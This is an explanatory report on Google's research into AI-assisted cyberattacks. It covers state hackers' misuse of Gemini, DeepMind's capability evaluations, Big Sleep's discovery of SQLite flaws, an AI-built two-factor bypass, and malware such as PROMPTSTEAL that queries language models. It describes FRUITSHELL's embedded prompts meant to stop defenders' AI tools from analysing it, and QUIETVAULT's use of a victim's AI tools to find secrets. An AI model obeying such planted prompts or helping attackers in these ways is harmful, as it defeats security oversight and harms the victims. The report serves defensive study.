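# Google's findings on AI-enabled cyberattacks, 2024 to 2026

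## The early 2025 verdict: faster attackers, no new capabilities

Two parts of Google publish evidence on how artificial intelligence changes cyberattacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks state-backed and criminal hackers and reports on their methods. Some of its evidence comes from activity on Gemini, Google's large language model (an AI model, trained on text, that can write prose, code and commands). The rest comes from Mandiant, the Google unit that other organisations call in to investigate breaches. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, develops Gemini and tests how far its models could help an attacker.

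A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code or input that uses one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability with a fix that many users have not yet installed.

Security specialists describe an intrusion as an attack chain, a sequence of stages from first research to the attacker's final goal. The defence company Lockheed Martin's version has seven stages. During reconnaissance, the attacker studies the target. During weaponization, they prepare malicious code or another means of attack, which they send to the victim in the delivery stage and trigger in the exploitation stage. Installation gives them lasting access, and command and control lets them direct the compromised machines. The last stage, "actions on objectives", is whatever the attack was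 for, such as theft or sabotage. An attacker has to get through the whole sequence, so an AI model's effect depends heavily on which stages it helps with.

### What hackers asked Gemini

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 29, 2025) examines how government-backed hackers and information operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, used the Gemini web application. Google identified the accounts from technical signals and behavioural patterns, according to Constantinescu's *Google Spotted Foreign Government Agents Using Gemini for Malicious Purposes* (2025). The research ran throughout 2024 and found groups from more than 20 countries, TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports.

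Iranian groups used Gemini the most, followed by Chinese and North Korean groups, while Russian groups made only limited use of it, according to Google's white paper *Exploring the real-world misuse of generative AI by threat actors*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Nation State Backed Groups Using AI for Malicious Purposes* (2025) reports that the groups wanted help with code and scripts, information about possible targets, background on publicly known vulnerabilities, and advice on what to do after a break-in. People running information operations used Gemini to do research, translate and produce content.

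*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a DeepMind paper that drew on GTIG's records, gives a more detailed list of the requests. It sorts them by stage of attack and doesn't name countries. For reconnaissance, hackers asked about international defence organisations and specific published vulnerabilities. For weaponization, they asked for fake company profiles and an encryption function for existing malware. Others asked for more persuasive messages for business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier. At later stages, hackers asked for help finding sensitive documents in large stores of data and automating theft from Gmail accounts they had already taken over.

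Some entries describe routine questions that any system administrator might ask a chatbot, about a character-encoding problem in a file-sharing program, for example, or the routing rules in a common framework for building websites. These entries fit Google's overall conclusion that the hackers used AI for research, troubleshooting and content, and did not develop novel capabilities with it. The hackers' attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards were basic and relied on publicly available prompts.

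The conclusion is still concerning because a group that writes its lures and fixes its scripts in half the time can go after more victims, and attackers don't need a novel technique to get most victims' data.

### What the account data cannot show

The January findings cover only accounts that Google could tie to a government, so they overrepresent groups that Google already knew or that made little effort to hide, and may miss a careful team using a new account. The ranking by country has the same weakness. Low recorded use of Gemini by Russian groups could mean that they had little interest in AI, preferred other models, or hid better.

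A study of Gemini also doesn't cover attackers' use of other models. An attacker can use another company's service, or download a model and run it on private machines, where no provider sees the requests. PROMPTSTEAL, a later piece of malware, queried another company's model, so a search of Gemini accounts would not have found it. A study of the web application also doesn't cover programs that send their requests through an API, the interface that software uses to reach a model.

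Google could not tell from a request for a better phishing email whether anyone sent the email or whether it worked. Hackers' use of AI in 2024 also did not show everything AI could do. That same year, Big Sleep, an AI agent built at Google, found a previously unknown flaw in the database software SQLite.

The January report is good evidence that many state-backed groups used a chatbot for ordinary work, but much weaker evidence that none of them had gone further. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) revised the verdict in its November 5 update, which said that attackers had moved past productivity gains and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in live operations. GTIG also widened its evidence. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published in May, combines Gemini data with Mandiant's breach investigations and the group's own research. *From Prompting to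 Autonomy*, a further report on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* blog, also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools. By November 2026 GTIG was describing exploit_agent, a system that exploits flaws with no human operator.

### Pricing an attack

The January verdict still held in March 2025, but Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a way to notice when it stopped being true. They argued that AI developers' existing tests, which scored models on hacking puzzles and knowledge quizzes, gave defenders little to act on. For example, if a model scores well at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its finished form, a company can't tell from that score alone whether to buy protection against reverse engineering or rewrite its plan for handling incidents.

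Rodriguez and colleagues instead ask how AI changes the attacker's costs. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, and writing an exploit or preparing a sophisticated deception is also slow, skilled work. The expense has largely limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a collapse in the cost of these stages. They separate "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases scale and speed. They also list new risks from autonomous systems. By these definitions, GTIG had found throughput uplift in January but no sign of capability uplift. Falling costs could lead to both, because an attack that becomes cheap enough for a well-funded group to repeat every week may also become affordable for groups that could not pay for it before.

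DeepMind proposes tracking the cost of attacks the way statistics offices track inflation, by repeatedly pricing the same basket of goods. Its "basket of cyber goods" is a set of typical attacks whose cost evaluators would re-estimate as models improve. The work has four stages: choose the attacks, find their bottlenecks, design tests aimed at those bottlenecks, and run the tests to estimate how much a model changes the cost.

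For the basket, the researchers analysed over 12,000 instances in which someone had tried to use AI in a cyberattack, together with incident data from GTIG and Mandiant and a public database of major cyber events. They favoured attacks that are common, that do serious damage, and that AI seemed likely to help with. Seven chains made the list:

- Phishing, in which a deceptive message gets the victim to reveal a password or open a malicious file. The researchers cite the 2016 leak of Democratic National Committee emails.
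- Malware, which includes ransomware, trojans and worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya.
- Denial of service, a flood of traffic that knocks a service offline.
- Man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker sits between two parties and reads or alters what they send each other.
- SQL injection, in which the attacker slips database commands into a website's input fields, as in the theft of payment data from Heartland in 2008.
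- Zero-day attacks, of which Stuxnet is the best-known example.
- Cross-site scripting, in which a malicious script planted in a web page runs in the browsers of visitors.

The 12,000 instances are attempts to use AI, successful or not. The misuse data behind the basket consists of Gemini activity by known groups, so it has the same blind spots as the January report. The researchers also chose attacks partly because they were likely to benefit from AI, which makes the basket more useful as an early-warning list than as a representative sample. If the cost of the attacks in the basket fell by half, the cost of cyberattacks in general would not necessarily fall as much.

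### Why bottlenecks matter

A bottleneck is a stage of an attack that demands significant time, skill or money. For a zero-day attack, the bottlenecks the researchers list include discovering the flaw, writing an exploit that works reliably across different systems, keeping the flaw secret, and striking before the software's maker issues a fix. Phishing has lower hurdles: gathering information about the target, preparing the malicious attachment or link, and getting it delivered.

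A hypothetical example shows why these stages deserve attention. If an attack takes 100 working days, with 60 spent on the exploit, 5 on delivery and 35 on everything else, a team with 1,000 days can complete 10 attacks. If AI halves the time spent on delivery, each attack takes 97.5 days and the team can still complete only 10. If AI instead halves the time spent on the exploit, each attack takes 70 days and the team can complete 14. In general, when a stage takes up a share *s* of the total time and AI cuts the time for that stage by a fraction *r*, the total time falls by a fraction *r* × *s*. Even if the exploit took no time, the other stages would still take 40 days, and one of them would become the bottleneck.

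To find real figures, Rodriguez and colleagues went through Mandiant's detailed reconstructions of past breaches and surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google. The experts estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, the NotPetya outbreak, the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the Equifax data breach. Each estimate was for a Google security expert of median skill working without AI. The researchers converted days of work into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called any stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

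| Stage | Cases in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

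Based on these averages, an AI model that halved the cost of weaponization would reduce the total cost of an attack by about 18%, while one that halved the cost of installation would reduce it by less than 2%.

The figures are rough, and the researchers treat them as relative costs. Ten people from one company produced them, and a single expert estimated six of the thirteen attacks, with feedback from a second. Removing SolarWinds alone lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500. The order of the top two stages seems more reliable than any of the dollar amounts. The order also matters for GTIG's findings because hackers were already asking Gemini for help with target research and scripts, among other things, and these tasks belong to the two stages that most often slow an attacker down.

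### Eleven challenges out of fifty

Rodriguez and colleagues would like the tests to measure how long the AI takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much skill the user still needs, and whether the model can repeat the task against many targets. These measurements would be used to produce a "cost differential score" for each model. They published a simpler first version, made up of success rates and a chart of where costs might fall. The chart covers six of the seven chains, leaving out cross-site scripting.

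The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The challenges came from Pattern Labs, a company that builds such tests and had kept these private, so the answers could not have leaked into the model's training data. The researchers set the model up as an AI agent that could issue a command, read the result and choose its next step. It could issue up to 30 commands per challenge.

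Gemini solved 11 of the 50. It solved both "strawman" tasks, which check little more than whether a model can follow instructions. It also solved 4 of 8 easy challenges, which a practitioner with limited experience could manage, and 4 of 28 medium ones, which require combining several steps. It solved one of the 12 hard challenges, which are difficult even for experienced practitioners.

Gemini succeeded in 40% of the tasks on operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is behind an attack), 30% of those on malware development, about 11% of those on reconnaissance and about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The model often got the details of a command wrong or invented options that did not exist, and in a long task one such error can make later steps fail. It also fell back on generic strategies, or got stuck trying small variations of an idea that had already failed.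 Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that Gemini did better on operational security because those tasks depended less on long sequences of exact syntax.

The researchers concluded that the model lacked the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that the AI of the day mainly added speed and scale. The test supports the first conclusion for this model under these conditions, although 30 commands is a tight limit, and a longer run or better tools might have raised the score. The second depends on the record of how hackers were using AI, because a success rate on puzzles measures neither speed nor scale. That record is subject to the limits of the account data.

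The researchers also criticized their own field for concentrating on exploiting vulnerabilities and paying too little attention to reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping a foothold after the first break-in). Their results support this for evasion, which was the model's best area. Gemini did badly on the reconnaissance challenges, yet real attackers kept using it for reconnaissance. Perhaps the challenges were harder than the tasks attackers give it. A model that would fail a technical exercise in mapping a network can still help a hacker by summarizing a company's staff and suppliers.

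### Later Gemini models

The 11 out of 50 is now a historical figure. Google DeepMind publishes cybersecurity scores for three models of the Gemini 4 generation, and they come from different and newer benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench | 68.0% | 71.0% | 70.7% (version 2) |
| SEC-bench Pro | 83.4% | 88.2% | 90.5% |
| ExploitGym | 42.0% | 54.8% | not given |
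| WebExploitBench 1.2 | not given | not given | 51.3% |

These scores can't be compared directly with the 2025 result because the tasks and set-up differ. Still, Argon and Carbon are almost 13 points apart on ExploitGym within a single generation, and SEC-bench Pro leaves little room to improve. Rival models are close on some of these tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, about level with Argon.

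Google judges danger by a separate standard, the "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, which is the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines these as the levels at which a model, without countermeasures, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Below each level is an alert threshold, a test result that indicates the model may reach the critical level before Google DeepMind runs its evaluations again.

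Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity by late 2025. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was more capable in this area but, like Gemini 3 Pro, remained short of the critical level, according to a passage of Google's model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a new assessment of Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, against the critical level for cybersecurity, and a section on independent external testing. Google's model page gives benchmark scores for Carbon and Neon but doesn't give their positions against the thresholds. Those positions can't be inferred from the scores, which count solved tasks and don't measure how much a model would help someone cause severe harm.

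Google released Argon cautiously, starting on October 1, 2026 with a select group of cyber defenders. They got the model without its usual guardrails through the Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google announced at the same time that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

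## AI that finds unknown flaws: Big Sleep and a criminal zero-day

Google began using language models to look for unknown flaws in mid-2023, before GTIG's January 2025 verdict. The work started at Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-day flaws, with a system called Naptime. Google DeepMind later joined the project, which became Big Sleep. In October 2024, the Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite that the database's existing automated tests had missed.

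### Naptime's tools

Glazunov and Brand (2024), the Project Zero researchers who introduced Naptime, thought that existing tests made language models look worse at this work than they were. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta, a model received the source code of a small program and had to reply immediately with an input that would break it. It could not write out its reasoning or try the input first. Human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it, often many times. Naptime gave a model four tools for working in the same way:

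- A code browser, which shows the source of any function or variable and every place that refers to it.
- A Python environment, for exact calculations and for building complicated inputs.
- A debugger, which runs the target program, pauses it at a chosen line and shows the values in memory.
- A reporter, with which the model declares success or gives up.

When the model reports success, a separate controller checks whether the program really crashed. A language model can write a persuasive account of a flaw that doesn't exist, so this check saves researchers from reading many false reports.

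Glazunov and Brand reported scores up to 20 times higher than Meta's. The largest gain was on buffer overflow tests, in which an input too long for its space in memory spills into neighbouring data. There the best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00. Part of that gain came from extra attempts, because Meta's figure was for a single try and Naptime's best runs had 10 or 20. The comparison is fairer when both sides get 20 attempts:

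| Test | Model | Without Naptime | With Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Advanced memory corruption | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Advanced memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The memory corruption scores come from a second round of tests, which the researchers ran after removing an easy crash that Meta had left in by accident. With only one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime (0.22) than without it (0.27). The tools helped when the model could make several independent attempts, each following a different idea.

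Glazunov and Brand still thought the system was far from useful in their daily work. Every test program contained a bug, and the model always knew how its input would reach the program. In real software, a large part of the job is working out where to look.

### Starting from an old bug

Big Sleep's developers got around this problem with variant analysis: starting from a known flaw or a recent code change and looking for a related bug nearby. Attackers already did this by hand, and Google Project Zero had kept seeing attacks that used variants of patched flaws. A known flaw also gives a language model a concrete theory to test. In *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, Willison identified this fit between the method and the models as a key insight of the project.

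For their first large trial on real software, the team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones. They gave the agent the description and text of each change, then asked it to search the current code for related problems that might remain unfixed.

The flaw it found was in a SQLite function that mishandled the row ID, the number that identifies each row. When a database query filters on a column, SQLite records the column's position in a field, normally as zero or a positive number, but it uses -1 for the row ID. The function subtracted 1 from this value and used the result as an index into an array, a row of numbered slots in memory. The index was valid for an ordinary column, but for the row ID it was -2, so the function wrote to memory two slots before the start of the array.

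In the team's tests of a release build (the kind ordinary users run), this stray write damaged part of a pointer, a value the program uses to locate something in memory. The function then used the damaged pointer on its next pass through the same loop. An attacker who can influence a pointer may be able to take control of a program. The team judged the flaw likely to be exploitable but didn't publish a working exploit.

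### The agent's route to the crash

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model than the one DeepMind later tested on hacking challenges. It started from a large change to how SQLite handles conditions in queries on virtual tables, which are tables that code generates on demand. The agent thought SQLite might now handle some of them incorrectly, and named two functions to examine. This first hypothesis was vague, and the flaw turned out to be in a third function.

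After reading more code, the agent adapted a test that came with the change and ran it. The test failed because it needed an extension missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent worked out the cause from the error message, searched the source code for available virtual tables, and chose one called generate_series, which produces a list of numbers. It still had not identified exactly what it was trying to trigger.

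A query on the new table crashed the program. The team had given the agent a debug build, which has extra checks that stop the program when a value is out of range, and one of them caught the negative index. The agent's reasoning became much more exact once it had the crash to work from. It traced the problem to the -1 that stands for the row ID, wrote a one-line query that filtered on the row ID, and confirmed that this query alone caused the crash. Its final summary was almost ready to send to SQLite's developers, who fixed the flaw on the day the team reported it, before it reached an official release.

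The debug build mattered because the same mistake might have corrupted memory silently in a release build. The model's training also helped. In other runs, it tried generate_series immediately, without looking up which tables were available, and the team remarked that its knowledge of SQLite seemed much better than their own.

### Was it a first?

The Big Sleep team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a new, exploitable memory-safety flaw (a mistake in how a program reads or writes memory) in widely used software. Google acknowledged that other AI tools had already found different types of flaw, according to ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*. Earlier in 2024, Team Atlanta, a competitor in an AI security contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had used one such tool to find a null-pointer dereference in SQLite.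 Such a flaw, in which a program follows a pointer that leads nowhere, usually only crashes the program. The discovery inspired the Big Sleep team to search SQLite for something more serious.

The claim is reasonable in this narrow form. The word "public" also matters, because neither companies nor intelligence agencies announce every flaw they find.

### Why fuzzing had missed it

SQLite's developers and Google had for years tested the database by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing missed this bug, although a fuzzer might be expected to generate the one-line query that triggers it. The main reason is that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, tested a build of SQLite without the generate_series extension, and another test program contained a version of the function from before the bug. A suitable set-up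 existed, but few people seem to have used it.

The team then tried to find the flaw again with AFL, a well-known fuzzer. They made sure its sample inputs contained the relevant keywords and ran it for 150 CPU-hours without success. AFL makes small changes to its samples and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. That strategy didn't help much with this flaw, because a query can run all the code in the faulty function without using the one value that breaks it. The team concluded that a fuzzer would find the flaw quickly only if it started from an example very close to the query that triggers it.

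This is a weak test of fuzzing in general. As the team admitted, AFL is poorly suited to database queries, because most of its random changes produce text that the database rejects at once. The team didn't publish how many runs the agent needed or what they cost, so nobody can compare its effort with the 150 hours. They thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

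That judgement was about the models of 2024. In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced twelve zero-days, all found by an AI system from the company AISLE. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes AISLE's account with approval. Fuzzers had already run for millions of CPU-hours on the OpenSSL code, so an untested build is a less likely explanation in this case. Fuzzing is still useful, and Chrome's security team, in Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), described it as especially good at finding bugs that arise when distant parts of a large program interact.

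### A flaw that attackers were preparing to use

In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about, listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-6965. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025) wrote that Google had predicted an attack using the flaw and prevented it, and that it believed no AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt before.

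Google told The Hacker News (2025) that people at GTIG had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but couldn't tell which flaw the attackers planned to use. GTIG passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw. *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025) added that a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. The clues had apparently narrowed the search considerably, as an earlier fix does in variant analysis.

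Outsiders can confirm that the flaw is real. It affected every version of SQLite before 3.50.2. An attacker able to insert database commands into an application could make a number overflow, causing SQLite to read past the end of an array. The flaw scored 7.2 out of 10 for severity, which is "high" on the standard scale, although Google called it critical. The planned attack is harder to verify. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* reports that Google declined to say who the attackers were or what clues it had found. Without the clues, nobody outside Google can judge how close the attack was, or how certain it is that Big Sleep found the flaw the attackers planned to use.

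The next month Google published 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software, including the Redis database, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. Their potential impact ranged from low to high. A Google spokesperson said in Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities* that the agent found and reproduced each flaw on its own, and that a human expert checked the findings before Google reported them.

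Later figures combine Big Sleep's results with those of other tools. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced CodeMender, an agent that repairs flaws, and had contributed 72 of its security fixes to open-source projects by that October. Big Sleep and CodeMender now check changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. Google says that in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, at least one of them serious, from reaching users. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs across two recent versions of the browser, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. That total covers bugs from every source, so it doesn't measure Big Sleep's work.

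### The criminal zero-day of May 2026

When Google announced CVE-2025-6965, Joyce wrote that attackers had not yet done anything with AI that people could not have done without it. Ten months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Well-known criminal hackers were working together to plan a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. Their exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password. GTIG alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

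GTIG had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals both find the flaw and turn it into a working exploit. Its published evidence is the script itself, which was full of tutorial-style explanatory comments and had detailed help menus, a tidy textbook layout, and a severity score that the model had made up. An unreported flaw has no official score, and a criminal has little reason to invent one, but a language model trained on many public write-ups of vulnerabilities might add one by following their format.

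These signs are good evidence that a model wrote much of the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the code. The type of flaw gives some support to GTIG's case for AI discovery, but people find flaws of this type too. Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, went further than GTIG and described the exploit as built entirely with AI (Tarre, 2026, *Google Cloud sets out AI security plan with Gemini & Wiz*).

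GTIG also said it did not believe the model was Gemini, but gave no separate reason. Google can search its own records of Gemini use, so it may have checked them and found no match. GTIG did not name the model it suspected.

The exploit worked only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password, so it would not have let criminals into every copy of the tool on the internet. But two-factor authentication protects people whose passwords have been stolen, so a way around it is valuable to criminals with many stolen logins.

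### Why a language model might spot a mistaken assumption

The flaw arose because the tool's developer wrote the code on the false assumption that something could be trusted. GTIG didn't publish the details. As a hypothetical example, a developer might skip the second login step for any request that appears to come from the company's own network, without considering that an outsider could fake the request's origin.

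A fuzzer would probably miss such a mistake because it looks for crashes. A program that lets someone in without the second step doesn't crash, since it is running as written. A tester could add a rule that no login may succeed without the second step, but would have to think of that rule beforehand. Static analysis tools, which scan code without running it, mostly look for known dangerous patterns, such as user input that reaches a sensitive command unchecked.

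A language model can read the code that enforces the second step, infer that the developer meant it to apply to everyone, and notice an exception that contradicts this purpose. GTIG considers the leading models good at finding this kind of contradiction, although they still struggle with large companies' complicated permission systems. The SQLite flaw was different, since a fuzzer with the right set-up and sample query could have found it.

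State-backed groups were also trying to find flaws with AI. One, which GTIG tracks as UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and asked for help finding holes in the built-in software of TP-Link devices. Other hackers experimented with a plug-in for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, that draws on more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities collected between 2010 and 2016 by WooYun, a Chinese bug-reporting platform. As in variant analysis, the model uses old flaws to look for new ones. GTIG did not report that either effort had produced a zero-day.

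## Malware that queries a language model while it runs

On November 5, 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described malware that, once on a victim's computer, sends requests to a language model and runs the code it gets back. GTIG called this a "new operational phase of AI abuse" and listed five malware families with novel AI features, though not all of them query a model while running.

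Some malware is written with AI's help but doesn't query a model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group later gave the example of LONGSTREAM, which hackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. A model probably wrote much of its code as camouflage, including 32 separate checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time. An analyst who has a copy of LONGSTREAM has all of its code, because none of it is generated during the attack.

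Malware that queries a language model while it runs contains a prompt in place of some of its code. The model supplies that code only when the malware runs, and the code may differ each time. This can make the file harder to recognise, but the malware needs an internet connection, access to a model and a usable answer.

### PROMPTFLUX

Antivirus programs traditionally recognise malware by signatures, which are distinctive patterns from files that analysts have already examined. PROMPTFLUX's author wanted Gemini to keep rewriting the malware's code so that the signatures would no longer match. GTIG found the malware in June 2025 while searching for code that contacted Gemini among files uploaded to VirusTotal, which checks them against many antivirus products. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), the author kept uploading new versions, probably to test whether antivirus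 products caught them.

PROMPTFLUX is a Windows script that opens a decoy installer to look like ordinary software. A component called "Thinking Robot" periodically queries Gemini through the API, using a key stored in the script, for code that would help the script avoid antivirus software. The script is designed to save the new version where Windows will start it automatically, and to try to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Another version prompts Gemini to rewrite the entire script every hour while preserving the decoy, the key and the instructions for the next rewrite.

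GTIG found no ability in the samples to compromise a device or network. The author had disabled the self-update function and limited the number of requests to Gemini. The script still saved Gemini's replies to a log file, which GTIG took as clear evidence that the author wanted malware that changes over time. That is a fair reading of the author's goal, but the log file doesn't show that a rewritten copy would run or escape detection.

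Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, doubted that Gemini's rewrites would help the malware evade antivirus software. In LinkedIn comments quoted by The Hacker News (2025), he said the request wrongly assumes that Gemini already knows how to do this. Nothing in the script ensured that a new version would differ from the last one or still work. GTIG could not identify the author, although the file names suggested a financially motivated criminal. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware.

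### PROMPTSTEAL

Unlike PROMPTFLUX, PROMPTSTEAL reached real targets. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, calls it LAMEHUG, and MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists both names. SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that CERT-UA belongs to, reported in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) that attackers posing as a ministry representative emailed the malware to government bodies from a hijacked account. CERT-UA linked the emails with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services, and GTIG attributes the malware to the same group.

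PROMPTSTEAL poses as a program for generating images. In the background, it contacts Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the AI platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens. In separate requests, it prompts the model for Windows commands that record details of the computer and its network, and for commands that gather office documents, PDFs and text files from the user's main folders. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands without checking them, then sends the results to the attackers' server.

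The model decides very little, because the attackers chose the goal, the folders and the file types in advance. It only turns their description into commands. The malware doesn't send the results back, so the model can't correct a command that fails on a particular computer or search for a more valuable document mentioned in another one, as an AI agent could.

Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at the US research organisation MITRE, called the operation "fairly primitive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. He saw no "intelligent control" in it and regarded it as a pilot. His team had already built a nearly identical prototype in its laboratory. In Underhill's *APT28’s Toolkit* (2025), Süleyman Özarslan, co-founder of Picus Security, called the method "hardcoding with extra steps", since a competent author could have put the same standard commands directly into the malware and avoided depending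 on an outside service.

Russo pointed out that querying a language model does have one advantage: a scanner that examines the file won't find the malicious commands. But the requests to the model are fixed too, so an antivirus company could write a signature for those instead.

It's also unclear how well the model's commands worked. CPO Magazine noted that CERT-UA had not said whether they succeeded. GTIG did find newer samples with added obfuscation and a different way to communicate with the attackers, which suggests that APT28 thought the malware was worth developing.

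### The other three families

GTIG saw three of the five families in operations and called the other two experimental:

| Family | What it does | Role of the language model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Opens a decoy installer and tries to spread | Gemini is meant to rewrite the malware | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects documents and system information | Qwen writes the commands | Seen in operations |
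| QUIETVAULT | Steals programmers' access tokens for GitHub and NPM | AI tools on the victim's computer search for more secrets | Seen in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Lets an attacker run commands on a computer remotely | None reported; its built-in prompts target defenders' AI tools | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTLOCK | Steals and encrypts files | An open model writes the attack scripts | Experimental |

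FRUITSHELL contains prompts meant to stop AI security systems from detecting or analysing it. GTIG doesn't report that FRUITSHELL queries a model for its own use, so only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT are examples of the new technique in real operations. QUIETVAULT uses command-line AI tools that the victim, a programmer, has already installed, so the attacker doesn't need a separate AI account, which a provider could close. QUIETVAULT sends what it finds to a public GitHub repository.

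PROMPTLOCK was a research prototype from New York University's engineering school. ESET, a security company, found it in August 2025 and announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, then learned of its origin two days later, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing, Md Raz, the doctoral student who led the paper on it, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. GTIG's November report labels PROMPTLOCK a proof of concept but lists it in a section on "threat actors" and doesn't mention the university.

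The prototype was much more autonomous than PROMPTSTEAL. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the model writes a script, the program runs it, and the model checks the result and suggests corrections if something went wrong. The model also picks out sensitive files and writes a ransom note tailored to the victim. The researchers split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and used no special tricks to get past the model's safeguards. The model still refused a few of the tasks.

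Raz and colleagues showed that open models could carry out the later stages of a ransomware attack in a laboratory. Their experiment began with the program already running on the victim's machine, and it did not test breaking in, gaining higher privileges, evading security monitoring or spreading to other computers, which are steps where real attacks can be stopped.

### How much does this malware matter?

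The evidence that attackers had begun using AI-enabled malware in live operations is much stronger than the evidence for GTIG's headline claim that such tools change their behaviour while running. The self-update function in PROMPTFLUX was switched off, PROMPTLOCK was academic research, and PROMPTSTEAL made the same requests on every computer.

Several security specialists thought the danger was small. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, called the discoveries "pretty minor" in an interview for *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025). He noted that attackers still cripple large companies for months by phoning a help desk and asking for a password reset. Martin Kraemer of the security training company KnowBe4 said that more than a third of the leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PROMPTLOCK, and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. These figures are less reassuring than he suggested, because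 many scanners could still have missed each one.

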